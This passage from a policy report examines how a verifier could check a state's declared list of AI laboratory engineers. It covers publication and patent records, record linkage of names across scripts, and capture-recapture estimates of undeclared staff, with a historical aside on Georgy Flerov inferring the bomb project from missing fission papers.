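If such errors are common, the study overstates how many staff have been abroad, and the United States would have old visa files on fewer than 15 of the 60 missing engineers. There is also an error in the other direction, because OpenAlex records only institutions connected with someone's publications. An engineer who took a master's degree in London and published nothing there would appear never to have left China.

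Allen instead searched by hand, using personal websites, LinkedIn, GitHub and similar pages. He looked for 31 people whom DeepSeek had named as core contributors or marked as having left, and found educational histories for 22. All the R1 core contributors he could trace had earned their degrees in China. He found two researchers with foreign doctorates through a paper outside the five in the Hoover study. A hand search is less likely to confuse an engineer with a hospital doctor, but it still failed for nine of the 31, even though these were some of the company's most prominent staff.

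The number of authors is an unreliable guide to the number of staff. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors and listed another 53 people separately, mostly data annotators, who label the examples used in training. Later papers credited 40 of the 53 as authors. The second paper came out four months after the first and had 156 authors. At least 49 of them were annotators or business and compliance staff, whom the first paper had not counted as authors, so the increase of 70 does not necessarily mean that the company hired 70 people.

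The author list in a paper can differ from the one in its online repository entry. For R1, nine people appear in only one of the two. Zegart and Johnston give the combined total as 200 in one place and 201 in another, but their details imply 199.

A report can also credit more people than the company employs. DeepSeek's V3 report credited 197 people, but Allen quotes an estimate from a month later, in January 2025, that the company had about 150 staff. The estimate may have been too low, or the credits may have included interns and people who had left.

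### Missing affiliations in the newest papers

A larger study shows how often catalogues omit where authors work. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched about 21 million articles for research that used AI language models. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen. He needed the country of each paper's first or last author to compare which models Chinese and other researchers chose.

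OpenAlex's record of the paper gave a country for the first or last author in only 42.6% of cases. Dunivin then searched the authors' profiles for an institution in the year of publication, which raised the figure to 77.1%. Even after this search, the figure was only 39.5% for papers from 2026 that used Qwen. The gaps were concentrated in the most recent papers, especially those whose first or last author had a Chinese name.

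| Year of paper | Country known, Chinese-named first or last author | Country known, other names |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 2024 | 92.1% | 88.4% |
| 2025 | 88.7% | 86.1% |
| 2026 (to June) | 62.8% | 77.2% |

Dunivin can't tell why. OpenAlex may be slow to process new papers, or many of the authors may be new to research and have almost empty profiles. His sample consists of papers that use the models, and few of those papers come from the laboratories that build them, so the percentages don't apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba. The percentages also rest on a looser standard than a verifier's, because he needed only a country for one of two authors, whereas a verifier needs an employer for every author.

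A verifier most needs help with the newest researchers, because they are the least likely to have a foreign visa file or an old LinkedIn profile. For a few laboratories, the verifier could avoid much of the problem by reading the affiliations printed on each paper. That takes longer than querying a catalogue, but each laboratory has only hundreds of papers.

### Patents and secrecy orders

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for about 20 years, in exchange for publishing how it works. The application names the inventors, who under American law are the people who contributed to the idea itself. Naming the wrong people can put the patent at risk, so a company has more reason to be accurate about inventors than about a paper's authors, but it will leave out engineers who only built what others conceived.

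American patent documents also print the city where each inventor lives. If the laboratory had filed American applications naming several of the 60 missing engineers, their home cities could help locate the undeclared office. Chinese applications give the applicant's address instead. The Chinese form also includes at least the first inventor's identity number, which the patent office does not publish but could give to a verifier.

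Chinese laboratories probably have more patents than laboratories elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* ranks China first in both AI publications and AI patent grants. Some companies file partly to get the tax benefits of high-technology enterprise status, which requires a firm to own relevant intellectual property.

Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing. If a laboratory hired an engineer in January 2026 and applied for a patent on her work in June, her name would appear in December 2027. Some names never appear. An American applicant who doesn't plan to file abroad can ask the patent office to keep the application private unless it grants the patent, and inventors can ask the Chinese and European offices to withhold their names. A laboratory may also prefer not to patent a training method, because competitors would learn the method from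 the application and the laboratory would struggle to prove that they were using it.

Governments can also keep inventions secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if a defence agency considers publication harmful to national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly, and about 6,000 have been in force in recent years. China has a separate procedure for secret patents. If the 60 engineers work on a secret state project, their inventions are the most likely to fall under such rules. A published patent can confirm an entry or supply a name to ask about, but almost nothing can be inferred from the absence of one.

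### Laboratories that publish less

Companies' share of published AI research has fallen from its peak. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. It has since fallen by 14%, which would leave it at about 9.5%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences up to 2024 and finds that the share of papers with an industry author has dropped notably since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Neither study looks at frontier laboratories separately, and they may have changed more than the rest of the industry.

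The reports on individual models are more directly useful to a verifier, but some have stopped appearing. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 report significantly late. The Llama 3 report had named its contributors, so a verifier who relied on credits would have lost track of Meta's staff when Llama 4 came out.

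Companies that keep their methods secret may still name their staff. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the number of parameters or the length of training for several of their largest systems, but OpenAI named its contributors to GPT-5. Competitors can use a list of names to decide whom to recruit, but they learn little from it about how the model works. An agreement might therefore be able to require credits even where companies refuse to publish anything else.

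Credits also depend on a public release. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what researchers expect laboratories to do with models that can carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. A laboratory doesn't need to publish a report on an internal model, so the people who built it might get no public credit.

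### Georgy Flerov and the missing fission papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then an air force lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

Flerov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist he had worked under, enclosing calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, he wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Flerov was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, and by 1942 their government was organising a project to build the bomb.

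Flerov knew the journals should have contained papers on fission. Fission had been a sensation in 1939, when, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was common knowledge that a bomb had come closer to reality. A review published in January 1940 covered nearly 100 papers on the subject, and a field that active doesn't usually run out of results to publish within two years.

In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had also discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger, a finding that should have drawn a response. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes Igor Golovin, who worked with Kurchatov, as saying that the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The quotation comes from a book written decades later, so hindsight may have influenced it.

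Academic physicists in 1940 also had good reason to publish, since their reputations depended on it and hardly any company stood to profit from fission. The main innocent explanation for the missing papers was the war, which had moved many physicists to radar and disrupted the post. That could explain a drop in the number of papers, but it was a less convincing explanation for the disappearance of a whole subject.

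Flerov had only a suspicion, but the Soviet government had better evidence. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, before Flerov wrote to Stalin. *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944), written by the state security chief, mentions important data received in 1942 and 1943 on the start of American work. An archive's introduction to a later letter from Kurchatov says that both scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to begin a small programme. A verifier without spies could have reached Flerov's conclusion but would have had trouble proving it.

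### Silence from an AI researcher

Suppose an AI researcher who used to publish three papers a year publishes none for a year. The more common such gaps are among people who are not on a secret project, the weaker this is as evidence that the researcher is on one. Suppose also that 60 of 5,000 researchers, roughly the number at the leading companies, are on a secret project, and that 95% of those 60 publish nothing. The chance that a researcher who publishes nothing is one of the 60 is then as follows.

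| Other researchers who also publish nothing | Chance that a silent researcher is on the secret project |
|---|---|
| 1% | 54% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 1.4% |

Before the verifier knew anything about her publications, the chance was 1.2%. Flerov's case was near the top of the table, because leading fission physicists rarely had nothing to publish. Nobody has measured the equivalent rate at frontier AI laboratories, but it is presumably much closer to the bottom. A researcher whose company has stopped publishing its methods may publish nothing because of a legal review, a product deadline or a manager who sees no benefit in helping competitors.

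As with travel and LinkedIn profiles, the evidence is stronger when a whole group stops publishing at once, such as eight regular co-authors. Even then, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. A gap of that length might only be a delay, so a verifier would do well to wait before asking them about it.

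A company has most reason to hide a cheaper way to train a large model, which a state breaking an agreement would also want to hide. If papers on efficient training disappeared, a verifier would therefore have to consider commercial secrecy as an explanation. Flerov could largely ignore it in 1942 because the missing papers were on nuclear fission, which then had almost no commercial value.

An agreement could make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban efficiency research, so both the researchers who obeyed and those who carried on in secret would stop publishing on it.

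## Matching one person across records, languages and scripts

A declaration might list an engineer as 王薇, while her passport has WANG WEI and a conference paper credits W. Wang. The verifier has to decide whether each record belongs to her before using it, a task statisticians call record linkage. This is easy when the records share an identity number, but foreign visa files, papers and online profiles rarely contain the number her tax office uses. Without it, the verifier has to combine names, birth dates, employers and degrees, none of which identifies her on its own.

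A false match links the records of two different people, and a missed match leaves one person's records unlinked. *Data linkage in medical research* defines the two usual measures of these errors, precision (the share of links that are correct) and recall (the share of true pairs that the method finds).

### From raw files to a decision

The verifier first cleans both files so that dates, capitals and accents are written the same way. Cleaning can also discard information. Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, simulated how well Germany could link its government registers for the 2031 census. They cut every name to its first part because many registers probably store only that. Otherwise, a man recorded as Thomas Peter in one file and Thomas in another would look like two people.

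Like Revelio, most linkage programs save time by comparing only records that already agree on something, such as surname or year of birth. This is called blocking. If a clerk mistyped the field used for blocking, the program never compares that person's two records, and no later step can recover the match. Schnell and Weiand therefore used eight blocking rules and compared any two records that satisfied at least one.

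The program then compares each pair field by field. Birth dates either agree or don't, while names get a similarity score. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that on one common scale, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 out of 1, though they are probably two people. "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50.

Finally, the program adds up the evidence for each pair of records. It links pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out this method in 1969. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that they proved it leaves the fewest pairs undecided for chosen rates of false and missed matches. Someone still has to choose those rates, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice of thresholds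 subjective.

The choice of matching program also affects the result. *FlexRL* (2026) compares eight methods, with their default rules, on part of a survey in which 898 pairs truly matched. One method found 721 of the pairs but also made 339,232 false matches. Another made no false matches but found only 20 pairs. The fields included sex and occupation, which are weak clues, so names and birth dates should give better results. Still, a state that disliked a result could probably find a program that gave a different one, unless the agreement had fixed the method in advance.

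### How much evidence a matching name provides

Fellegi and Sunter score a field that agrees as log₂(*m*/*u*), where *m* is the chance that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person, and *u* is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. The score is in bits, and each bit doubles the odds of a match. If *m* is 0.95, typing errors, moves and name changes make the field disagree in 5% of pairs that belong to the same person.

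| Field that agrees | Chance of agreement between different people (*u*) | Bits added if *m* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Common surname, such as Wang | 7% | 3.8 |
| Rare surname | 1 in 10,000 | 13.2 |
| Birth date | 1 in 10,000 | 13.2 |
| Employer with 1,150 staff in a file of a million | 0.115% | 9.7 |
| University that 2% of the file attended | 2% | 5.6 |

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free record-linkage program Splink, notes that people whose ages span about 30 years have roughly 10,000 possible birth dates. A shared birth date of January 1 is weaker evidence that two records belong to the same person, because clerks sometimes enter that date when they don't know the real one.

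If a file of a million people contains one record for the engineer, the odds that a randomly chosen record is hers are about a million to one against, or a starting score of about −20 bits. The fields therefore have to add about 20 bits to reach even odds. A match on the surname Wang and the birth date adds only 17 bits, which makes the chance that the record is hers about 11%, because the file would contain about 70,000 people called Wang and about seven of them would share her birth date by coincidence. A match on the rare surname and the same birth date would bring the chance to 99%.

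A mismatched field lowers the score. A different birth date subtracts about 4.3 bits and also loses the bits a match would have added, so one typing error in the date changes the total by 17.5 bits. That is more than a match on either a common surname or an employer can restore on its own.

If the employer matches too, in addition to the name Wang and the birth date, the chance that the records belong to the same person rises from 11% to 99%. The verifier gets the same result by searching only the laboratory's payroll. The starting score is then about −10 bits, because the search covers 1,150 people instead of a million. Doing both would wrongly count the employer twice.

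Related fields can also cause double counting, though less obviously. Suppose the verifier has no birth date and the two records agree on the surname Wang, the laboratory and the university. Adding the bits in the table gives a 35% chance of a match. But the laboratory may recruit heavily from that university, so that perhaps 20% of its staff studied there, compared with 2% of the whole file. In that case, once the records agree on the laboratory, agreement on the university adds only 2.2 bits instead of 5.6, and the true chance is 5%. It is this low because about 80 of the laboratory's staff would be called Wang, and about 16 of them would have attended that university.

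Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns about the same problem with cities and postcodes, and with gender and first names. A verifier can drop one of the related fields or estimate how often both match. To make that estimate for a laboratory, the verifier needs to know where its staff studied, which the declaration could supply.

### Names in different scripts

A change of script can lose much of the information in a name, as it does with Chinese names. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 2,000 Han Chinese surnames are in use, but that the 100 most common cover about 87% of people. Given names vary much more in characters than in Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters. "Wang Wei" can be 王伟, 王威, 王维 or 王薇. If 1 in 2,000 people have the given name 薇 but 1 in 100 have a given name spelled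 Wei, writing 薇 in Pinyin reduces the identifying information it provides from about 11 bits to 6.6.

Journals that print only an initial for the given name make this worse. She and colleagues mention that in 2011 one index credited "Y. Wang" with 11 papers a day because it had treated hundreds of people as one author.

The order of names also causes errors. Chinese puts the surname first, but many English-language databases put it last. A clerk can't always tell which name is the surname, since some names, such as Wei, can be either. Dasanaike altered American voter records to see which changes made linkage programs fail. The programs that compare spellings handled typing errors and nicknames, but failed when the first and last names were swapped.

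Korean, Arabic and Cyrillic names often have the opposite problem, because one name can have several Latin spellings. The Korean surname 이 can be Lee, Yi or Rhee, محمد can be Muhammad or Mohamed, and Юрий can be Yuri, Yury or Iurii. The spelling of Chinese names can also vary by place. The surname 张 is usually Zhang in Beijing, Chang in Taipei and Cheung in Hong Kong. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, shared spellings raise *u* and variant spellings lower *m*, and both weaken the evidence from comparing names.

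Banks face the same difficulty when they check customers against sanctions lists. According to AML Analytics' *Fuzzy Matching in AML Screening* (2026), Britain's sanctions office fined the Bank of Scotland £160,000 in November 2025 after the bank's system failed to match a variant spelling of a sanctioned customer's Russian name. AML Analytics sells services in this area, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

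Passports partly standardize how names are spelled. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets passport standards, recommends Latin equivalents for Cyrillic and Arabic letters in a passport's machine-readable lines. Under its table, Юрий becomes IURII, so two countries that read the same passport will record the same spelling. The rules don't cover the spelling a person uses on LinkedIn or in a paper, and a Latin spelling such as WANG WEI doesn't show which Chinese characters are in the name. The rules also change, so a person's old and new passports may differ. China now writes the surname 吕 as LYU, while older documents often have LV or LU.

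A researcher's ORCID number could link her papers even if she is W. Wang in one and Wei Wang in another, as long as she attaches it to all of them. Many senior and inactive researchers reportedly don't have an ORCID number. Researchers also register themselves, so someone who wanted to separate her secret work from her past could open a second account.

An agreement could avoid much of the difficulty of matching names by requiring each entry to give the person's name in its original script, the passport spelling, any former names, and the date and place of birth. This would be a small burden for an honest state. A state that wanted matches to remain doubtful would prefer to list only a name such as "Wang Wei", which could refer to several people.

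### A test with Chinese physics papers

She and colleagues tested how much difference Pinyin makes by creating two versions of the same 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals. They kept the Chinese text in one version, and in the other they converted the authors' names to Pinyin and translated the titles, abstracts and keywords into English. Converting the names reduced the number of distinct names from 81,177 to 68,601.

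Their program took papers with the same author name and decided that they had the same author if any of four conditions held:

1. The papers shared a co-author.
2. The authors' affiliations were nearly the same.
3. The titles, abstracts and keywords were very similar.
4. One paper cited the other.

Shared co-authors settled the most names, and affiliations came next. The other two conditions together settled fewer than 400 names in either version.

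Two native Chinese speakers checked the program's accuracy by examining 80 pairs of papers with the same author name. The program had classified half the pairs as by the same person and half as by different people.

| | Chinese characters | Pinyin |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.953 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| F1, which combines the two | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| False matches among the 80 pairs | 0 | 2 |
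| Missed matches among the 80 pairs | 10 | 9 |

Across the whole collection, 87.3% of the people identified in the Chinese version had exactly the same papers in the Pinyin version.

These results suggest that a Pinyin name can be good enough when the verifier also knows someone's colleagues and employer, but the sample is small. The program made no false matches among the 40 pairs it linked in the Chinese version, which is still consistent with a true false-match rate of about 7%. The 80 pairs also leave out the hardest cases, because both names in each pair had the same Chinese characters. The test therefore did not check whether the program could tell 王伟 from 王维 once both were written as Wang Wei.

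The 87.3% probably makes the method look better than it is as well. The researchers chose the thresholds for similar content to make the two versions agree, although that condition determined the result for few names. More than 45,000 of the Chinese names appeared on only one paper, so the program had nothing to join for them in that version.

The conditions suit academic physics, where people tend to publish repeatedly with the same colleagues, but a payroll has no co-authors or citations. The physicists also were not trying to hide. If the 60 missing engineers moved to a new institute, worked only with each other and stopped citing their old papers, the program could link them to their earlier work only by subject.

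### Matching with language models

Language models may help match names across scripts because their training text contains the same people and places under several spellings. Dasanaike built EnsembleLink, a program that uses small, freely available models to find the most likely matches and then rank them. He compared it with Splink and fastLink, two widely used programs based on Fellegi and Sunter's method.

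In a search for North Carolina voters among a million records, using names and birth years, all the programs tested linked nearly every voter correctly. EnsembleLink also matched many names in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian or Spanish to their English forms, while Splink and fastLink matched few. EnsembleLink can compare 1,000 names with a million records in about ten minutes on a single graphics processor, so it could handle a list of 800 declared names.

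Splink and fastLink did better in one test that resembles a verifier's task. Dasanaike removed the correct record for one in five voters, so the right answer for those voters was no match. A program that ranks candidates always has a best one, even for someone who isn't in the file, so it needs a cut-off to report no match. The two older programs beat EnsembleLink when each program used a cut-off that needed no labelled examples.

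Language models can be very unreliable when asked directly whether two names belong to the same person. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 601 pairs of names for the same people, including pseudonyms and birth names. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, correctly matched 35.1% of the pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. It correctly rejected more than 98% of pairs that belonged to different people. A larger model adapted for Indian languages matched 75.2% of the same-person pairs in Devanagari but rejected only 65.6% of the different-person pairs.

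Pseudonyms are harder to match than the names on a typical payroll, and newer models may do better. But the study also found that much of Qwen's error came from its threshold for answering yes. Adding one constant to its score raised its average accuracy on the two kinds of pair from 52.5% to 87.9%. A verifier should therefore use a model's score instead of its yes-or-no answer, and set the threshold using known pairs in the script it is checking.

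Language models may be more useful for matching employers' names than people's. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) found that language models made 92% fewer false matches than the best conventional method on organisations' names and addresses, and detected 11% more true ones. Another model generated the difficult test cases, though the researchers reviewed them. They left out personal names because these are difficult to transliterate, so the result doesn't show that the models can match a name such as Wang Wei.

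### How often government files fail to match

Schnell and Weiand simulated the linking of official records. They created a synthetic German population of 80.2 million, added errors to its records and tried to link them under 1,458 sets of conditions. When the records had no common identity number and no duplicate entries, average precision was always above 99.9%. Average recall ranged from 90.8% to 99.3%, depending on the number of errors and the fields available.

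| Fields used, with the most errors | Average recall | Missed matches if the same rate applied to 800 people |
|---|---|---|
| Name, birth date and sex | 90.8% | 73 |
| The same, with place of birth | 96.8% | 26 |
| All fields, including birth name and address | 97.3% | 22 |

Place of birth contributes most to matching, which is a good reason to require it in a declaration. However, the error rates are guesses. Schnell and Weiand took them from a study of young people in Hamburg and multiplied them by 4, 8 or 16 to allow for errors that build up over time.

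Identity numbers don't remove the matching problem if officials have to add them to an existing file, because finding the right number for each person is itself record linkage. Schnell and Weiand cite a pilot in which officials had to find people from Germany's weapons register in the tax file, and could add tax numbers for only about 90% of them.

A test with real English hospital records gave similar results. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data* reports that a national algorithm made 0.2% false matches and missed 4.1% of true ones among children's intensive care records. Missed matches were more common among ethnic minority patients. The same might happen to a laboratory's foreign engineers if payroll clerks find their names unfamiliar, so a careless verifier could suspect foreign staff more often than others.

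### What the errors do to the declaration

If all 800 declared engineers are on the payroll and the verifier misses 4.1% of the matches, 33 of them will appear to have no payroll record. The same 33 will also appear to be workers on the payroll whom the state didn't declare. One spelling error can therefore look like two violations, a false entry and an omission. Missed matches also distort estimates of how many people the list omits, because they cause one person to be counted more than once, as *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* explains.

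The verifier can find many of these errors by comparing the names left unmatched on each list. It would have 33 from the declaration and 383 from the payroll, made up of the 350 other staff and the same 33 engineers. If each record took 15 minutes to review, the lowest figure Schnell and Weiand assume for detailed checks, the work would take about 100 hours. A verifier with one laboratory can therefore check everyone by hand, whereas the German census might need 66 people for a year to resolve 450,000 cases from a single register.

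Some people go unmatched because they have no record in the other file. *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* gives the example of an American surgical register, where many patients didn't match Medicare claims because Medicare didn't cover them. A declared engineer may likewise be missing from the social insurance file because another organisation employs her.

A false match is more dangerous than a missed one because it removes a person from the unmatched records that get reviewed. If an undeclared Wang Wei is matched to a declared Wang Wei, nobody will review her record. Suppose two randomly chosen engineers have a 1 in 20,000 chance of sharing a full name in Pinyin. Each of the 60 engineers missing from the list then has about a 4% chance of sharing a name with someone on it, so matching by name alone would hide about two of them. Comparing birth dates as well would almost always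 prevent these false matches.

Another safeguard is to let each declared person match only one payroll entry. Even if the program confused the two women called Wang Wei, one of them would be left unmatched. This works only if the payroll lists each person once and the declared Wang Wei is on it.

A verifier looking for omissions should require strong evidence before it accepts a match, because a false match may hide someone who was left off the list, whereas a missed match only takes some extra time to check.

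### Settling a disputed match

The state and the verifier will sometimes disagree about whether two records belong to the same person, so they should settle the rules before either has a result to defend. They could agree on which fields to compare and on the program, its version and its thresholds, then test this setup on people whose identities both sides already know. The test should include the scripts and name orders found in the declaration. A program like EnsembleLink has an advantage because both sides can run it on their own computers and get the same answer. With a commercial model, they might have to send staff records to the company that runs it, and the company could withdraw the model.

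People should review the doubtful pairs, but they make mistakes too. In She and colleagues' study, the two reviewers initially disagreed on 10 of the 80 pairs. *How LLMs are changing screening* (OpenSanctions, 2026) describes an arrangement that a verifier could borrow. One language model judges a possible match, another looks for reasons to distrust that judgement, and a person decides if they disagree. With human reviewers, a third person whom both governments accept could settle disagreements.

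The state then needs a chance to explain by a set deadline. The explanation should rest on evidence other than the disputed record, such as an old passport, a degree certificate or a marriage certificate that accounts for a new surname. If a foreign visa file contains the engineer's fingerprints, she could settle the question in a few minutes by giving them again. She should be able to correct her own details without proving her employer's innocence.

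The verifier should also avoid giving the state every unmatched name, because the state could then see which of the 60 the verifier has missed. It could instead mix the doubtful names with others it has already matched, and request the same documents for all. The two sides might prefer to compare encrypted lists, but then nobody could look at a doubtful pair and recognise that Cheung and Zhang were the same name.

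Some pairs will remain unresolved, and the agreement should allow for that, since a coincidence of spelling can't prove a violation. Clerical errors are a likely explanation if the unresolved names are scattered across the laboratory, but if 20 of them belong to people in the same office in another city, the verifier has a good reason to visit it.

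## Estimating how many people the list leaves out

After matching the declaration to another source, the verifier can use the overlap between them to estimate how many people are on neither. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose a biologist nets and marks 100 fish in a lake, releases them, and later nets another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish, so the lake holds about 500. Here, the declaration is the first catch and the other source is the second.

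### The estimate from two lists

Suppose the state declares 800 people, and the verifier finds 500 covered staff through their online profiles, 400 of whom are on the declaration.

| | Has a profile | No profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Not declared | 100 | 100 (estimated) | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The declaration names 80% of the staff who have profiles. If it also names 80% of those who don't, then the 800 people it names are 80% of a total of 1,000. The formula is *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of people on both. Here it gives 800 × 500 / 400 = 1,000.

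The verifier can name 100 of the 200 missing people, because it has their profiles. It has no record of the other 100 and only infers that they exist. The 95% interval for the total is about 969 to 1,031, but it covers only chance variation and not the errors described below, which can be much larger.

The method can work even when the state chooses whom to omit, as long as declared and undeclared staff are equally likely to appear in the second source. This holds in the example, where half of each group has a profile. Drawing a random sample of all covered staff would ensure this condition is met by design, but profiles would meet it only by coincidence.

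### Missing people created by matching errors

If the verifier misses 5% of the true matches, it finds 380 people on both lists instead of 400. The estimate rises from 1,000 to about 1,053 (800 × 500 / 380), which adds 53 people who don't exist.

The same error can make an honest state appear to have left people out. Suppose the laboratory has 800 covered staff, the state declares them all, and 400 have profiles. If the verifier matches only 380 of the profiles, it will estimate a total of 842. Of the 42 people who appear to be missing from the list, 20 are declared engineers whose names the verifier failed to match, and the other 22 do not exist but are added by the calculation. It would be hard to tell a real omission of 60 people from an error of this size.

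False matches have the opposite effect, according to *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019), a review of how researchers estimate deaths in armed conflicts. If the verifier confuses ten undeclared engineers with declared people of the same name, the overlap rises to 410 and the estimate falls to 976. Duplicate entries within a list raise the estimate.

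### How secrecy breaks the assumptions

Besides correct matching, the formula assumes a closed population, meaning that nobody joins or leaves while the verifier collects the lists. It also assumes that the lists are independent and that everyone has some chance of appearing. A secret project can break all of these assumptions.

Staff turnover violates the first assumption even when the state hides nobody. If 30 of the 500 people with profiles have left the laboratory, they don't belong on the declaration, and the correct total is 800 × 470 / 400, or 940. Those 30 outdated profiles account for 60 of the 200 apparent omissions. A state could increase the error by moving engineers between employers around the date of the declaration.

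Independence fails if the state tells the people it omits to delete their profiles. If 80 of the 100 undeclared engineers with profiles delete theirs, the verifier finds only 420 profiles and estimates a total of 840 engineers instead of 1,000.

The state can also read the profiles. If it declares everyone who has one and leaves out 200 people who don't, all 500 profiles will match and the estimate will be exactly 800. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues describe a similar problem, without any deceit, in Syria, where one group documenting deaths copies records that others have published. The copying increases the overlap between the lists, so deaths appear better documented than they are. A verifier could reduce this risk by using a source that the declaring state can't see, such as another country's visa files.

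Dependence between lists sometimes makes the estimate too high. In Guatemala, one project collected testimony about killings through Catholic communities and another through communities that had supported the guerrillas. People who trusted one project tended to avoid the other, so the lists overlapped less than independent lists would have. The same could happen if declared engineers stayed off LinkedIn for security reasons while undeclared contractors advertised their work there.

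The last assumption fails for people who aren't on any list. Suppose the original example's estimate of 1,000 staff was accurate, and the state then sets up another team of 60 whom it neither declares nor allows to have profiles. The verifier's counts are still 800, 500 and 400, so the estimate is still 1,000, as it would be if the hidden team had 600 people.

| Situation | True total | Declared | Profiles | On both | Estimate |
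|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Verifier misses 20 matches | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 380 | 1,053 |
| 30 profiles are out of date | 940 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 80 undeclared staff delete their profiles | 1,000 | 800 | 420 | 400 | 840 |
| State declares everyone with a profile | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| 60 more staff are on no list | 1,060 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 1,000 |
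| 600 more staff are on no list | 1,600 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 1,000 |

This assumption is fairly safe in the study of war deaths, because people rarely die or disappear without anybody noticing. The review notes a possible exception for projects that refuse to record certain victims, and a state hiding a laboratory is in effect running such a project. People with a very small chance of appearing are almost as much of a problem. The review describes a proposal to estimate only the number of people whose chance of appearing exceeds some threshold, rather than the whole population. A verifier that did this would be estimating the number of reasonably visible staff and leaving out the ones it is most worried about.

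### What a third list adds

A third list lets the verifier test whether the first two are independent. Suppose that, in the case where 80 undeclared engineers deleted their profiles, research papers name 30% of all staff, declared or not.

| | Named in papers, has a profile | Named in papers, no profile | Not in papers, has a profile | Not in papers, no profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 120 | 120 | 280 | 280 |
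| Not declared | 6 | 54 | 14 | ? |

Among the people named in papers, half of the declared staff have profiles but only a tenth of the undeclared staff do. If the same pattern holds among people not named in papers, the 14 undeclared staff in that group who have profiles are a tenth of its undeclared staff, and another 126 have no profile. Adding these 126 to the 874 people the verifier can see gives 1,000, the true total. The estimate from the declaration and profiles alone was 840.

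The estimate depends heavily on a few people. If three of the six undeclared authors with profiles deleted their profiles, it would rise from 1,000 to 1,140. Adding lists can help, but it also divides the same people into more groups. Going from three lists to seven raises the number of possible combinations of lists a person could appear on from 7 to 127, and many of those combinations may contain nobody.

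However many lists the verifier has, it can't check the group that is on none of them. In the example, the verifier assumed that the link between being declared and having a profile was the same for people who publish and people who don't. A secret team that never publishes might make that assumption false without changing any of the seven visible numbers. Manrique-Vallier (2023), in *Discussion on "The central role of the identifying assumption in population size estimation"*, writes that this family of problems still has no general solution.

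### Census coverage surveys

Census offices use capture-recapture to estimate how many people they missed. After the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau surveyed a separate random sample of homes and matched the residents to census records. It estimated that the national total was about 0.2% too low, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But it also estimated that the census had undercounted Hispanic residents by about 5% and Black residents by 3.3%, and overcounted non-Hispanic white residents by 1.6%. Because a nearly correct total can hide large omissions in some groups, a verifier would do well to estimate omissions separately for each office or type of job.

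Some people, such as immigrants without legal status or tenants who aren't on the lease, have reasons to avoid both the census and the survey. The bureau partly corrects for this by using birth, death and other records to estimate how many men there should be for each woman. If the survey finds too few men in a group, the bureau raises the estimate. A verifier has no comparable outside figure for how many engineers a country should have.

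With a right of inspection, it could still copy the random sample by picking rooms and shifts at the laboratory at random, recording everyone present and matching them to the declaration. The resulting record would be a much better second list than online profiles, although it would miss anyone working in another city.

### The dispute over deaths in Peru

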